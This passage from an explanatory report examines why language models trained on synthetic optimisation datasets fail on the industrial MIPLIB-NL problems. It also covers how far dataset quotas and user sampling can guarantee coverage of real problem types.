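The three systems trained on synthetic optimisation problems did about as well as GPT-5.1 on the textbook sets but solved almost none of the industrial problems. OptMATH's result is especially informative because Lu and colleagues drew on MIPLIB to choose its problem types. Including a problem type in a dataset evidently does not ensure that a model trained on it can solve industrial problems of that type.

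Problem size explains only part of the gap. Average accuracy was 20.4% on problems with at least 10,000 variables and constraints, but still only 32.3% on those with fewer than 500. Modelling mistakes, such as omitted capacity constraints, caused 48.3% of the failures. Programs that did not run caused another 45.0%, and timeouts caused the rest.

The data files also account for some of the difficulty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the same 4B model on OptMATH problems in different formats. It solved 7.7% of MIPLIB-NL before training, 16.8% after training on problems with the numbers in the text, and 21.8% after training on the same problems with the numbers in files. Training on a mix of formats gave 23.6%. Training on textbook problems therefore carries over to some extent, and changing the format can help without adding new types of problem.

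More recent language models also score much lower on MIPLIB-NL than on textbook problems. In September 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported MIPLIB-NL scores of 29.1% for GPT-5.5, 39.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three solved more than 90% of the problems in NL4Opt.

MIPLIB-NL is not a random sample of industrial problems either. According to *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026), the library's collection contains 1,065 models selected from 5,721 submissions. Li, Lu and colleagues then chose models they could translate reliably. A score on MIPLIB-NL can reveal a serious gap in a dataset's coverage, but a high score would not show how well a language model handles a particular firm's problems.

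### What quotas can guarantee

A quota sets how many items of each declared type a dataset must contain. For *OptSkills*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues took 300 problems from OptMATH: 75 linear programmes, 75 mixed-integer programmes, 75 programmes with only whole-number variables, and 75 nonlinear programmes of two kinds. The dataset met its quotas exactly, but the system that learned reusable modelling instructions from it left most of the industrial problems in MIPLIB-NL unsolved. It solved 26.9%, compared with 22.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

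A pipeline can guarantee a quota if it counts the items after all filtering and can establish the type of each one. Code can read some properties from an optimisation model, such as its number of constraints or whether it has whole-number variables. Other labels, such as "delivery route", are reliable if the item came from a generator for that type. If a language model assigns the labels, its mistakes can make the count wrong.

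Quotas do not limit errors, so each type still needs its own audit, especially if the pipeline needed many retries to fill the quota.

A dataset can cover every broad type of problem and still miss many combinations of features. A production problem might or might not include a sales limit, a fixed cost for starting a machine, or a discount for large orders. With 20 such optional features, there are 1,048,576 combinations, more than five times the number of items in OptMATH. A pipeline can require every feature, or every pair of features, to appear a certain number of times, but it cannot include every combination.

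To find out whether the declared types match what users need, the pipeline's builders must sample users' problems. Suppose a firm draws 299 requests at random from last year's records, and experts find that all of them belong to a declared type. The firm can then state with 95% confidence that more than 99% of last year's requests belong to a declared type. Nobody can draw a random sample of all real-world optimisation problems, because no list of them exists. Even the firm's own records do not contain the problems it will face next year.
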